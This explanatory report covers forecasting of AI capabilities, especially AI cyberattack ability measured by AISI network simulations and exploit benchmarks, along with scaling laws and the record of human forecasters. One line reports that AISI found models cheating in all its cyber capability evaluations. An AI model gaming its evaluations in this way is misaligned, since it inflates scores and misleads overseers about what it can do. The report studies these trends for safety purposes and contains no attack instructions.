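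Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from big gains on a few difficult tests. Anthropic's Firefox test, which is not part of the index, shows a similar gap between Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. It measures whether a model can exploit flaws in Firefox 147 that the next version fixed. In earlier work, Opus 4.6 exploited the flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then built a formal test of 250 trials, in which Mythos Preview succeeded reliably. It could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

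The result is striking, but the test has two limitations. The test environment left out some of the browser's normal protections, so success in it is not the same as breaking into an ordinary user's computer. Almost all the successes relied on the same two flaws, so the 250 trials provide less evidence than 250 independent ones would. When Anthropic removed those two flaws and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. The gain can't be expressed in months because nobody had fitted a trend to results on this test.

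### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

Before Mythos Preview appeared, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had fitted a trend to time horizons on cybersecurity tasks. AISI calculates these horizons for an 80% chance of success, whereas METR uses 50%. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of less than 3 at the older rate and almost 6 at the newer one.

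AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. The newer trend didn't depend on any one model, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. A forecaster who followed AISI's data would have had to switch to a faster trend within three months, and their forecast would still have been too low by April.

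AISI couldn't determine how far above the trend line the two models were because its task set has few long tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. They did this even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to keep results comparable over time. Without that limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

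AISI also runs longer tests in simulated computer networks, where a model starts with access to the network and has to complete a whole attack by itself. The table shows the results AISI published between April and December 2026.

| Published | Simulated network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, earlier version | None |
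| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 |

The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding three times in ten. Its lead was less dramatic in the average number of steps completed, which AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives as 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

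Zero Energy is harder because it has stronger security controls and AISI didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the two models' success as part of a rapid advance since April. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

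The test conditions favored the models. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, notes that AISI had switched the safeguards off. Thesis9 adds that no security team monitored the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test therefore measured what the model can do against an undefended target, and an attacker would need more than that against a company with an alert security team.

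AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). This informal forecast underestimated AI progress. But AISI's three networks differ in difficulty and nobody has put them on a common scale, so there is no trend line to compare the results with. The missed forecast therefore doesn't show that either Astra model was far above trend. On the general index, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 and GPT-6 Astra scored 169, a difference of about seven months of progress at the trend's pace, but on Zero Energy GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely and GPT-6 Astra succeeded completely.

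### What blurred the picture

In the spring of 2026, sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes this impression partly to saturated tests. Both models scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, and the difference became visible only when researchers published harder tests.

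Scores can also saturate well below 100%. In ExploitGym, one of the harder tests, models have to build exploits for 898 flaws, but its creators estimate that only 60 to 70% of the flaws allow an attack that counts as a success. Epoch AI treats 65% as the maximum when it adds this test to the Cyber-ECI. A model that scored 60% might therefore have almost nothing left to gain. A forecaster who assumed a ceiling of 100% would underestimate that model's current ability and overestimate how much its score could still rise.

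Some of the confusion arose because people applied test results from an early version of Mythos Preview to the much stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Developers save copies of a model during training, known as checkpoints, and some testers had evaluated an early checkpoint whose hacking ability was very close to that of GPT-5.5.

In AISI's tests, the newer checkpoint doubled the success rate on The Last Ones and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower. AISI warns that estimates of the frontier can change like this without any new release. Each point on a trend line therefore needs an exact version and date, because a forecaster who enters the early checkpoint's score for April will miss most of the jump.

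The number of tokens a test allows can also change the trend. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens in its network tests, forty times the limit for its shorter tasks, and performance was still improving at that limit. It found that recent models benefit most from a higher limit. A fixed low limit will therefore understate recent progress, while a limit that rises over time will combine gains from better models with gains from using more tokens. AISI later reported that raising such limits changes how fast frontier capabilities appear to improve. It also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which can inflate scores if testers don't notice.

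Spending matters even more for the evidence from real software. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organizations recorded each month. The count exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May, just after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models to search for flaws. An organization that searches much harder will find more flaws even if its tools are no better.

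Evidence from individual projects is mixed. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. In curl, a widely used program whose developers had reportedly already run several AI tools on their code, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

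### Which hacking gains were jumps

The strongest case for a jump is Mythos Preview's gain in exploit development. AISI had fitted its trend line before the model existed, so hindsight can't explain the result, but AISI's tasks were too easy to show the size of the gain. Epoch AI could estimate the size, but only with an index it assembled in June, when it already knew many of the scores. The two measurements have different weaknesses, and both put the model clearly above trend. Even the lower end of Epoch AI's interval is three months ahead of trend, and Anthropic's general-ability result also suggests a jump.

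GPT-5.5's gain was probably a smaller jump. Its interval starts at one month, which is close to ordinary variation around a line, though the model also exceeded the trend AISI had fitted beforehand. The gain matters more as evidence about pace, because a rival company's model would not have been expected to rise above the same line within weeks if Mythos Preview had been a one-off. According to The Decoder, AISI regards the capabilities first seen in Mythos Preview as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. That makes further gains likely but doesn't establish a new slope, and in May AISI still considered it unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

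The success on Zero Energy shows that models had become much more capable since the spring. It is consistent with either a faster pace or steady progress past the point where the whole attack becomes feasible. No benchmark for finding flaws is hard enough to separate the leading models, and the real-world counts don't distinguish ability from spending. Mythos Preview may have made a jump in finding flaws too, but the evidence doesn't show one.

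## How smooth scaling laws can hide sharp gains on tasks

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra differed far more on the Zero Energy network than on the general index. Researchers have studied the same mismatch more closely in the training of language models. If they know how much computing power goes into training a model, they can often predict very accurately how well it will predict text, but they find it much harder to predict which tasks it will be able to do.

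### From compute to loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its loss on a token is −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If q is 10%, the loss is 2.3, and if q is 50%, the loss is 0.7. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over many tokens.

A scaling law is a formula that predicts this loss from the size of the training run. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used one, which in simpler notation is

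L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited N and D, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate E and the other constants from smaller models.

Training compute C, the total number of arithmetic operations, is proportional to N × D, so a bigger model leaves less compute for data. The best split keeps the last two terms of the formula in a fixed proportion. They then shrink together as compute grows, and the law becomes

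L − E ∝ C^(−ab/(a + b))

This is a power law. If a and b are both 0.3, for example, the exponent is −0.15, and each tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of the remaining loss above E. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) report in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such curves have spanned more than seven orders of magnitude.

Even this first step can depend on how many combinations of training settings are tried. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million. They couldn't see a law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256.

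### From loss to task success

To forecast a test score, researchers then need a second formula that converts loss into accuracy. A common choice is an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

As the loss L falls past L₀, accuracy rises from b, roughly the score from guessing, toward a ceiling of a + b. Researchers fit the four constants (unrelated to those in the scaling law) separately for each task.

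In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested this second step by itself. They gave the formula the true loss, so any error had to come from the conversion. Across 66 tasks, its accuracy forecasts were still off by 3.56 percentage points on average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the formula missed by 3.6 points, barely better than the 3.9-point error from predicting the average of earlier results.

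Smooth scaling laws can hide sharp gains on tasks partly because two models can have the same average loss and be good at different things. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy from its losses on individual tokens and its test scores during the first fifth of its training. This reduced the average forecasting error to 1.99 points.

The S-shaped curve also assumes that accuracy rises steadily as loss falls, but on many tasks it doesn't. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, was noisy, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly. Sudden gains therefore account for only part of the remaining 61%, and for some of those tasks a trend line would have been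 too optimistic.

A task's category also depends on how researchers run the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models were too similar in loss. The 39% figure comes from a single set of experiments, so it may not hold for other models and tests. Even so, a forecaster can't assume a task will follow the curve without checking.

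### A task with many steps

Steady improvement on each step of a task can also produce a sharp gain on the whole task. Suppose a task has several steps, all of which must succeed, and each step has the same chance of success regardless of what happened before. The chance of completing the task is then the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Reliability per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 50 steps | Success over 200 steps |
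|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost 0% |
| 97% | 74% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 90% | 60% | 13% |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% looks like a modest gain if we score each step separately, but it makes the model about 120 times as likely to get every step of a 50-step task right.

Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, connect this arithmetic to model size. They measured how often the correct next token was among a model's top guesses, using 24 models from four families. If r is that share and S is the number of parameters, −ln(r) shrinks as a power law in S. The chance of getting n tokens in a row right is then

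r^n = exp(−c × n × S^(−α))

where c and α are constants. This chance stays near zero for small models and then climbs, even though r follows a smooth law throughout.

By Yue and colleagues' formula, going from 10% to 90% success takes the same multiple of model size whether the task has 10 steps or 200. A longer task delays the rise and lengthens the period in which every model scores about zero. They write that a larger n (more steps) makes the transition sharper, which is true if we plot success against the reliability of each step rather than model size.

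How sudden the gain seems therefore depends on how quickly the error rate falls and how often anyone tests. If the error rate per step halved every six months, success on the 50-step task would take about ten months to rise from 0.5% to 22%, and nearly ten more to reach 60%. A test with 20 attempts would probably miss the start of the rise, because a model with a 0.5% success rate fails all 20 attempts about 90% of the time. The forecaster would see a series of zero scores, followed a year later by a model that succeeds a quarter of the time.

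Real tasks don't follow the table exactly. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes will succeed more often than the table shows, and a single very hard step can keep the success rate low however reliable the other steps are. A low success rate is still a concern when an attacker can easily try again. At 0.5% per attempt, 200 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

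Wei and colleagues brought wide attention to sudden gains of this kind in 2022. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models improved in the same way only at 68 billion parameters, with about five times the compute of that GPT-3 model. On MMLU, models trained with around 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better.

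Another of their examples shows that flat scores across model sizes can be misleading. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same general design and about eight times the compute.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued instead, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the sudden leaps came from the way researchers scored answers. If a four-digit sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, the score stays near zero and then shoots up as models grow. If the score measures how far each answer is from the correct one, the same models improve gradually. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete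 learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply.

Wei and colleagues had already found something similar on six of their emergent tasks, where the loss on the correct answers improved while the scores were still at chance. But they couldn't tell from the loss when the scores would start to rise. They also pointed out that sudden gains occurred on multiple-choice tests, where a lack of partial credit for long answers can't be the cause.

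The choice of metric explains many sudden gains, but later experiments showed that it doesn't explain all of them. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, rescored MMLU and a similar Chinese exam by the probability a model assigned to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain point.

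The critique is most useful to forecasters as advice on where to look for early signs. It doesn't remove the danger when harm depends on completing the whole task, as with an attack meant to shut down a power grid. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview had only a moderate lead in the average number of steps completed, but it was the first model to finish the attack. Other harms can happen before an attack is complete, such as when an intruder steals files long before the last step, and for those the smooth measure is the better guide.

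A forecaster who uses a smooth measure as a warning must also know what level of that measure leads to success on the whole task. Windows on Theory notes that we may not know how to break a complex task into predictable parts until someone has solved it. In that case, even a perfect forecast of the loss leaves the date of the dangerous gain uncertain.

### Success and failure at the same size

Most scaling studies train one model at each size, because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of very small models. In one experiment, they taught 200 models at each size to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

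At many sizes, the models split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that couldn't. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model at each size would have seen either steady progress or a sudden breakthrough, depending on the random seeds. The first successes did appear abruptly, once models had enough layers, but most runs at that size still failed.

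Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in real language models. They replaced part of each model in Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, with random values, then retrained 80 copies on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 10% exam questions, some copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored near 0% on MMLU, while the others scored 25% or more. Copies of a model three times as large all scored around 25% or higher. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the scoring method didn't cause it.

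The better group's score of 25% is what guessing would give on a test with four options, so that group had mostly learned to answer in the right format. Nobody knows how much this kind of luck affects the most advanced models, because training many large models from scratch would be far too expensive.

If luck matters at that scale, a single number is a poor forecast. Suppose half of all training runs would produce a model that scores 90% on a dangerous task, and the other half a model that scores 0%. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 45%, a score that no model would get. A predictive distribution with peaks at 0% and 90% would be correct. The chance that at least one developer produces a model with the ability also rises with the number of developers. If each of five companies had an independent 20% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is 67%.

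Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside language models for the cause of sharp gains. An attention pattern determines how much each earlier token contributes to a model's next prediction. The researchers studied public Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs with different random seeds at each size and copies saved throughout training. In one task, the model is given a sequence of numbers followed by the start of the same sequence, and must continue the repetition. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smallest never did. The ability appeared abruptly and at a different point in each run, though larger models acquired it earlier on average.

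The researchers then compared the saved copies from just before and just after the ability appeared. They took the attention patterns from 16 influential parts of the later copy and inserted them into the earlier one, which recovered most of the gain. This is good evidence that learning the patterns caused the jump. The tasks were simple and the models tiny by current standards, so the same mechanism may not explain sudden gains in hacking. But if larger models also learn abruptly, a developer who tests a model partway through training could miss an ability that the finished model has.

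### Seeing a gain before it arrives

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews research suggesting that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable. One approach to predicting them is to measure very small success rates. A test that allows one attempt per problem can't distinguish a success rate of one in 100,000 from zero. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) let the model keep trying until it succeeded once or twice, for up to 100,000 attempts. Their method, PassUntil, then calculates the success rate by dividing successes by attempts.

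They found that success on several tasks followed exp(−cN^(−α)), the same kind of curve as in the many-step example. They fitted this curve to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the success rates of models with 2.4 billion. They did this for two series of models trained on different data.

| Task | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Error relative to actual |
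|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Writing code, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% | 3% |
| Understanding dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 2% |
| Naming films from emojis | 0.31% | 0.26% | 19% |

The 0.05% error highlighted in the abstract is the lowest of the four forecasts. The forecasts also didn't reach far ahead, since the 2.4-billion-parameter models used only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest models in the fit. On at least five of eight further tasks, which required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples, success grew faster than the formula allows, so extending it from small models would have given forecasts that were too low. PassUntil also doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where guessing hides tiny improvements.

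Another method is to fine-tune a smaller model, which means training it further on examples of one task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so at a smaller scale, than models that see only a few examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning data moves this starting point further. They described a model's score as

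score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

where B is the base score, A is a slope, and E is now the loss at which the score starts to rise. They estimated how E changes with the amount of fine-tuning data and extended the pattern back to the few examples in a prompt.

Researchers used only models with 3 billion parameters to predict where models with up to 13 billion would begin to improve. The predictions worked for models trained with up to 4.3 times as much compute on MMLU, 3.9 times on school maths problems, 2.3 times on a grammar test and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. If the compute used in the largest training runs quadrupled every year, those ranges would give about six months to a year of warning.

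The forecast gives less information about how fast improvement continues than about when it begins. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to a hard programming test that Meta's LLaMA 2 models almost completely failed. They predicted that improvement would begin at around 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), but they couldn't check this because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion. They warn that fine-tuning may work less well when a task combines many different skills, as a long cyberattack does.

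A proxy metric is an easier measurement used in place of the score a forecaster cares about. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) fed expert solutions into a model and recorded, for example, how often the expert's next token was among the model's top five predictions. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict much of a correct solution this way.

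Patel and colleagues tested this on the training run of one model, OLMo-3-7B. They used the first 80,000 training steps to forecast its accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests after 1.4 million steps, or about 18 times the compute. The typical error averaged 2.4 percentage points for forecasts from the proxies, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. The proxies were the best of the three on only five of the ten tests, but they gave fewer large errors. Patel and colleagues haven't shown that the method works across models of different sizes or on tasks in which a model acts on its own. Using it for a dangerous task would also require someone to write out expert solutions.

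*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the best performance developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. For each level of compute, it estimates the score that 98% of finished models fall below. At 10²⁴ operations, the estimate was 54% on a set of hard maths problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

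They fitted these limits to models from one period and checked them against models from the next three months, at compute levels that both periods covered. On four of six tests, the share of new models below the limit stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That is a good result for an estimate of near-best performance, although a 2-point shortfall would mean twice as many models above the limit as expected. On the maths problems, the limit kept rising, so estimates from earlier models were too low.

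### Gains from post-training and tools

The rising limit in maths shows that a law in pretraining compute leaves out gains from post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions, solve problems or work in a particular field. Post-training can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after post-training and found that pretrained models were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that relies heavily on knowledge, but far below it on maths and instruction-following. A forecast from pretraining alone would therefore have missed much of what the finished models could do.

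A new post-training method can therefore raise the limit for models of every size at once. The reasoning models of 2024 are a likely example. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for such changes by counting how many new models exceed the old limit. The count can show that the forecast is out of date, but only after the first of those models exist.

Tests on small models can also mislead researchers about a new technique. Wei and colleagues describe early work on chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps. The technique improved results on maths word problems only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Training models to follow instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but helped at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got the instruction-following gains in smaller models of a different design, so these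 thresholds weren't fixed. Still, anyone who had tested either technique only on small models of the original design would have concluded that it didn't work.

Tools can produce a sharp gain even when the model doesn't change. Suppose a model attempts the 50-step task with 97% reliability per step, and someone adds a program that catches two-thirds of its mistakes in time for the model to correct them. Reliability per step rises to 99% and success on the whole task rises from 22% to 60%, while the pretraining loss stays the same. The gain comes when someone writes the program, which may be long after the model's release. A safety test without the program would also understate what the model can do with it. A forecaster who relies on a compute law therefore needs separate estimates for post-training and tools, including the chance of a large improvement between one model and the next.

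## How forecasters have done on AI capabilities

A forecaster can allow for a sudden gain by using a wide enough predictive distribution, and one who updates often may see it coming. To test whether forecasts of AI capabilities are too low, we need to compare predictions recorded in advance with what happened. Most of this record comes from a few surveys and individual forecasts made since 2022.

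### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were experts in relevant fields, such as AI or pandemics, or superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which now have known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

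| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups gave all four results less than a 50% chance, and the superforecasters were further off on each one. But across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, the two groups were about equally accurate.

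Over the 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation.

The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. We can therefore learn little about AI from their success. A forecaster who predicted no change would have missed all four results in the table.

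### Trend or no change?

The probabilities alone aren't enough to tell why the AI forecasts were low. A forecaster who gave the eventual MATH score a 9.3% probability might have centred the forecast on the past trend or on the score at the time. For the Olympiad, the trend and the current result were almost the same, because no AI had won gold.

On the climate technology questions, both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress, and experts did so by more. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million.

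The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI. A general reluctance to predict large changes fits this pattern better than simple trend-following, which gives no obvious reason for their forecasts to fall on the same side of the experts' both times. But reluctance can't fully explain their forecasts, since even the superforecasters expected far more progress on climate technology than occurred.

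### A virology test and a laboratory trial

Biologists and biosecurity experts made a larger error about what AI could do in their own field. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey of 46 such experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median respondent expected AI to take until after 2030 to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in laboratory experiments.

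The researchers then had virologists take the test and found that AI had already reached the milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Shrinkage toward trend is unlikely to explain an error of five years or more, because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The respondents probably misjudged how good AI already was, which would make their dates wrong even if they had the rate of progress right.

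The error also affected their risk estimates. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached the milestone. Anyone who gave the lower figure because the milestone seemed years away was underestimating the risk fivefold by their own reasoning.

In a later study, forecasters' predictions were too high. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless type of virus.

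Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the results with predictions from 77 people.

| Median forecast or result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other. With so few successes, the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. The trial therefore can't rule out that AI doubled the success rate, but it rules out the 27% that the median forecaster expected. Superforecasters again predicted the smallest effect, and this time they came closest.

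These results are compatible with the virology test, because AI can give excellent written advice that a beginner still can't carry out in the lab. Forecasters underestimated the model's knowledge and overestimated what untrained people could do with it, so a safety framework can't treat a forecast of one as a forecast of the other.

After learning the results, the forecasters expected a 7% success rate with AI if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Their forecasts had moved most of the way to the one result they had seen. That is reasonable if hands-on skill is the obstacle, but it gives little weight to the possibility of a model that is much better at coaching beginners.

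### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. This survey is a fairer test than a collection of famous failed forecasts, because AI Digest fixed the questions and deadline in advance and published all the results. The table lists the questions that had numerical answers, as Epoch AI reports them. The last column shows how many of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the result.

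| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
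| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert's solution gets 1. The median forecast was almost exactly right. But the result it was compared with came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the problems, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher.

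The forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was also nearly perfect, but it combined two opposite errors. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the record score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. Part of the apparent jump came from a difference in testing, since the 25% was OpenAI's own figure and Epoch AI measured 18.7% for o3.

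Forecasters overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, by 7 points. Progress slowed before the score reached the high 80s. Some forecasters had reasoned, sensibly, that scores climb quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its curve, and that companies would train hard for such a well-known test.

Among the benchmarks, forecasters made their largest error on Cybench, which uses tasks from professional hacking competitions. Some respondents argued that the tasks were hard but didn't consider how fast scores were rising. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. They may have been right about the models' ability but wrong about what companies would publish. Neither group erred by following the trend in hacking scores too closely.

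OSWorld tests whether AI can use a computer for simple tasks. Epoch AI first recorded a result of 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which raised the forecast's error from about 6 points to 13. The test's creators also replaced or altered most of the tasks during the year, so the starting and final scores are hard to compare.

Because scores flatten near 100%, we can compare these errors better with the S-shaped formula behind the ECI. If each benchmark had a slope α of 1, forecasters would have underestimated capability by 1.0 units on Cybench and 0.6 on OSWorld, and overestimated it by just under 0.6 on SWE-bench Verified. The Cybench error is still the largest, but the other two nearly cancel.

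The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, and 65% for the same change in model autonomy. Both happened. The median forecast for a rise from medium to high for biological, chemical and similar weapons was 30%, and that happened too. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, so the 40% forecast for it could not be checked.

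A single event can't show that 30% was too low, since events with that probability should happen three times in ten. The respondents' reasoning is more informative. Many doubted that AI could give meaningful help to people with only basic training, and Epoch AI considers GPT-5.2 to have met that standard. But the laboratory trial found no such effect from earlier models, and the risk level is a company's judgement about its own model, not a measured success rate.

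Revenue gives the clearest example of a trend-based forecast that was too low. Many respondents assumed that revenue would keep growing two to three times a year, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. They also started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, when the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Actual revenue was 1.9 times the forecast, and the outdated starting figure and the faster growth each account for a factor of about 1.4.

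Respondents' 80% intervals were better calibrated than the revenue question alone would suggest. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of them contained the result. But all respondents faced the same seven outcomes, so over a hundred intervals on one question test the group only once. An 80% interval also doesn't show how much probability a respondent gave to extreme outcomes.

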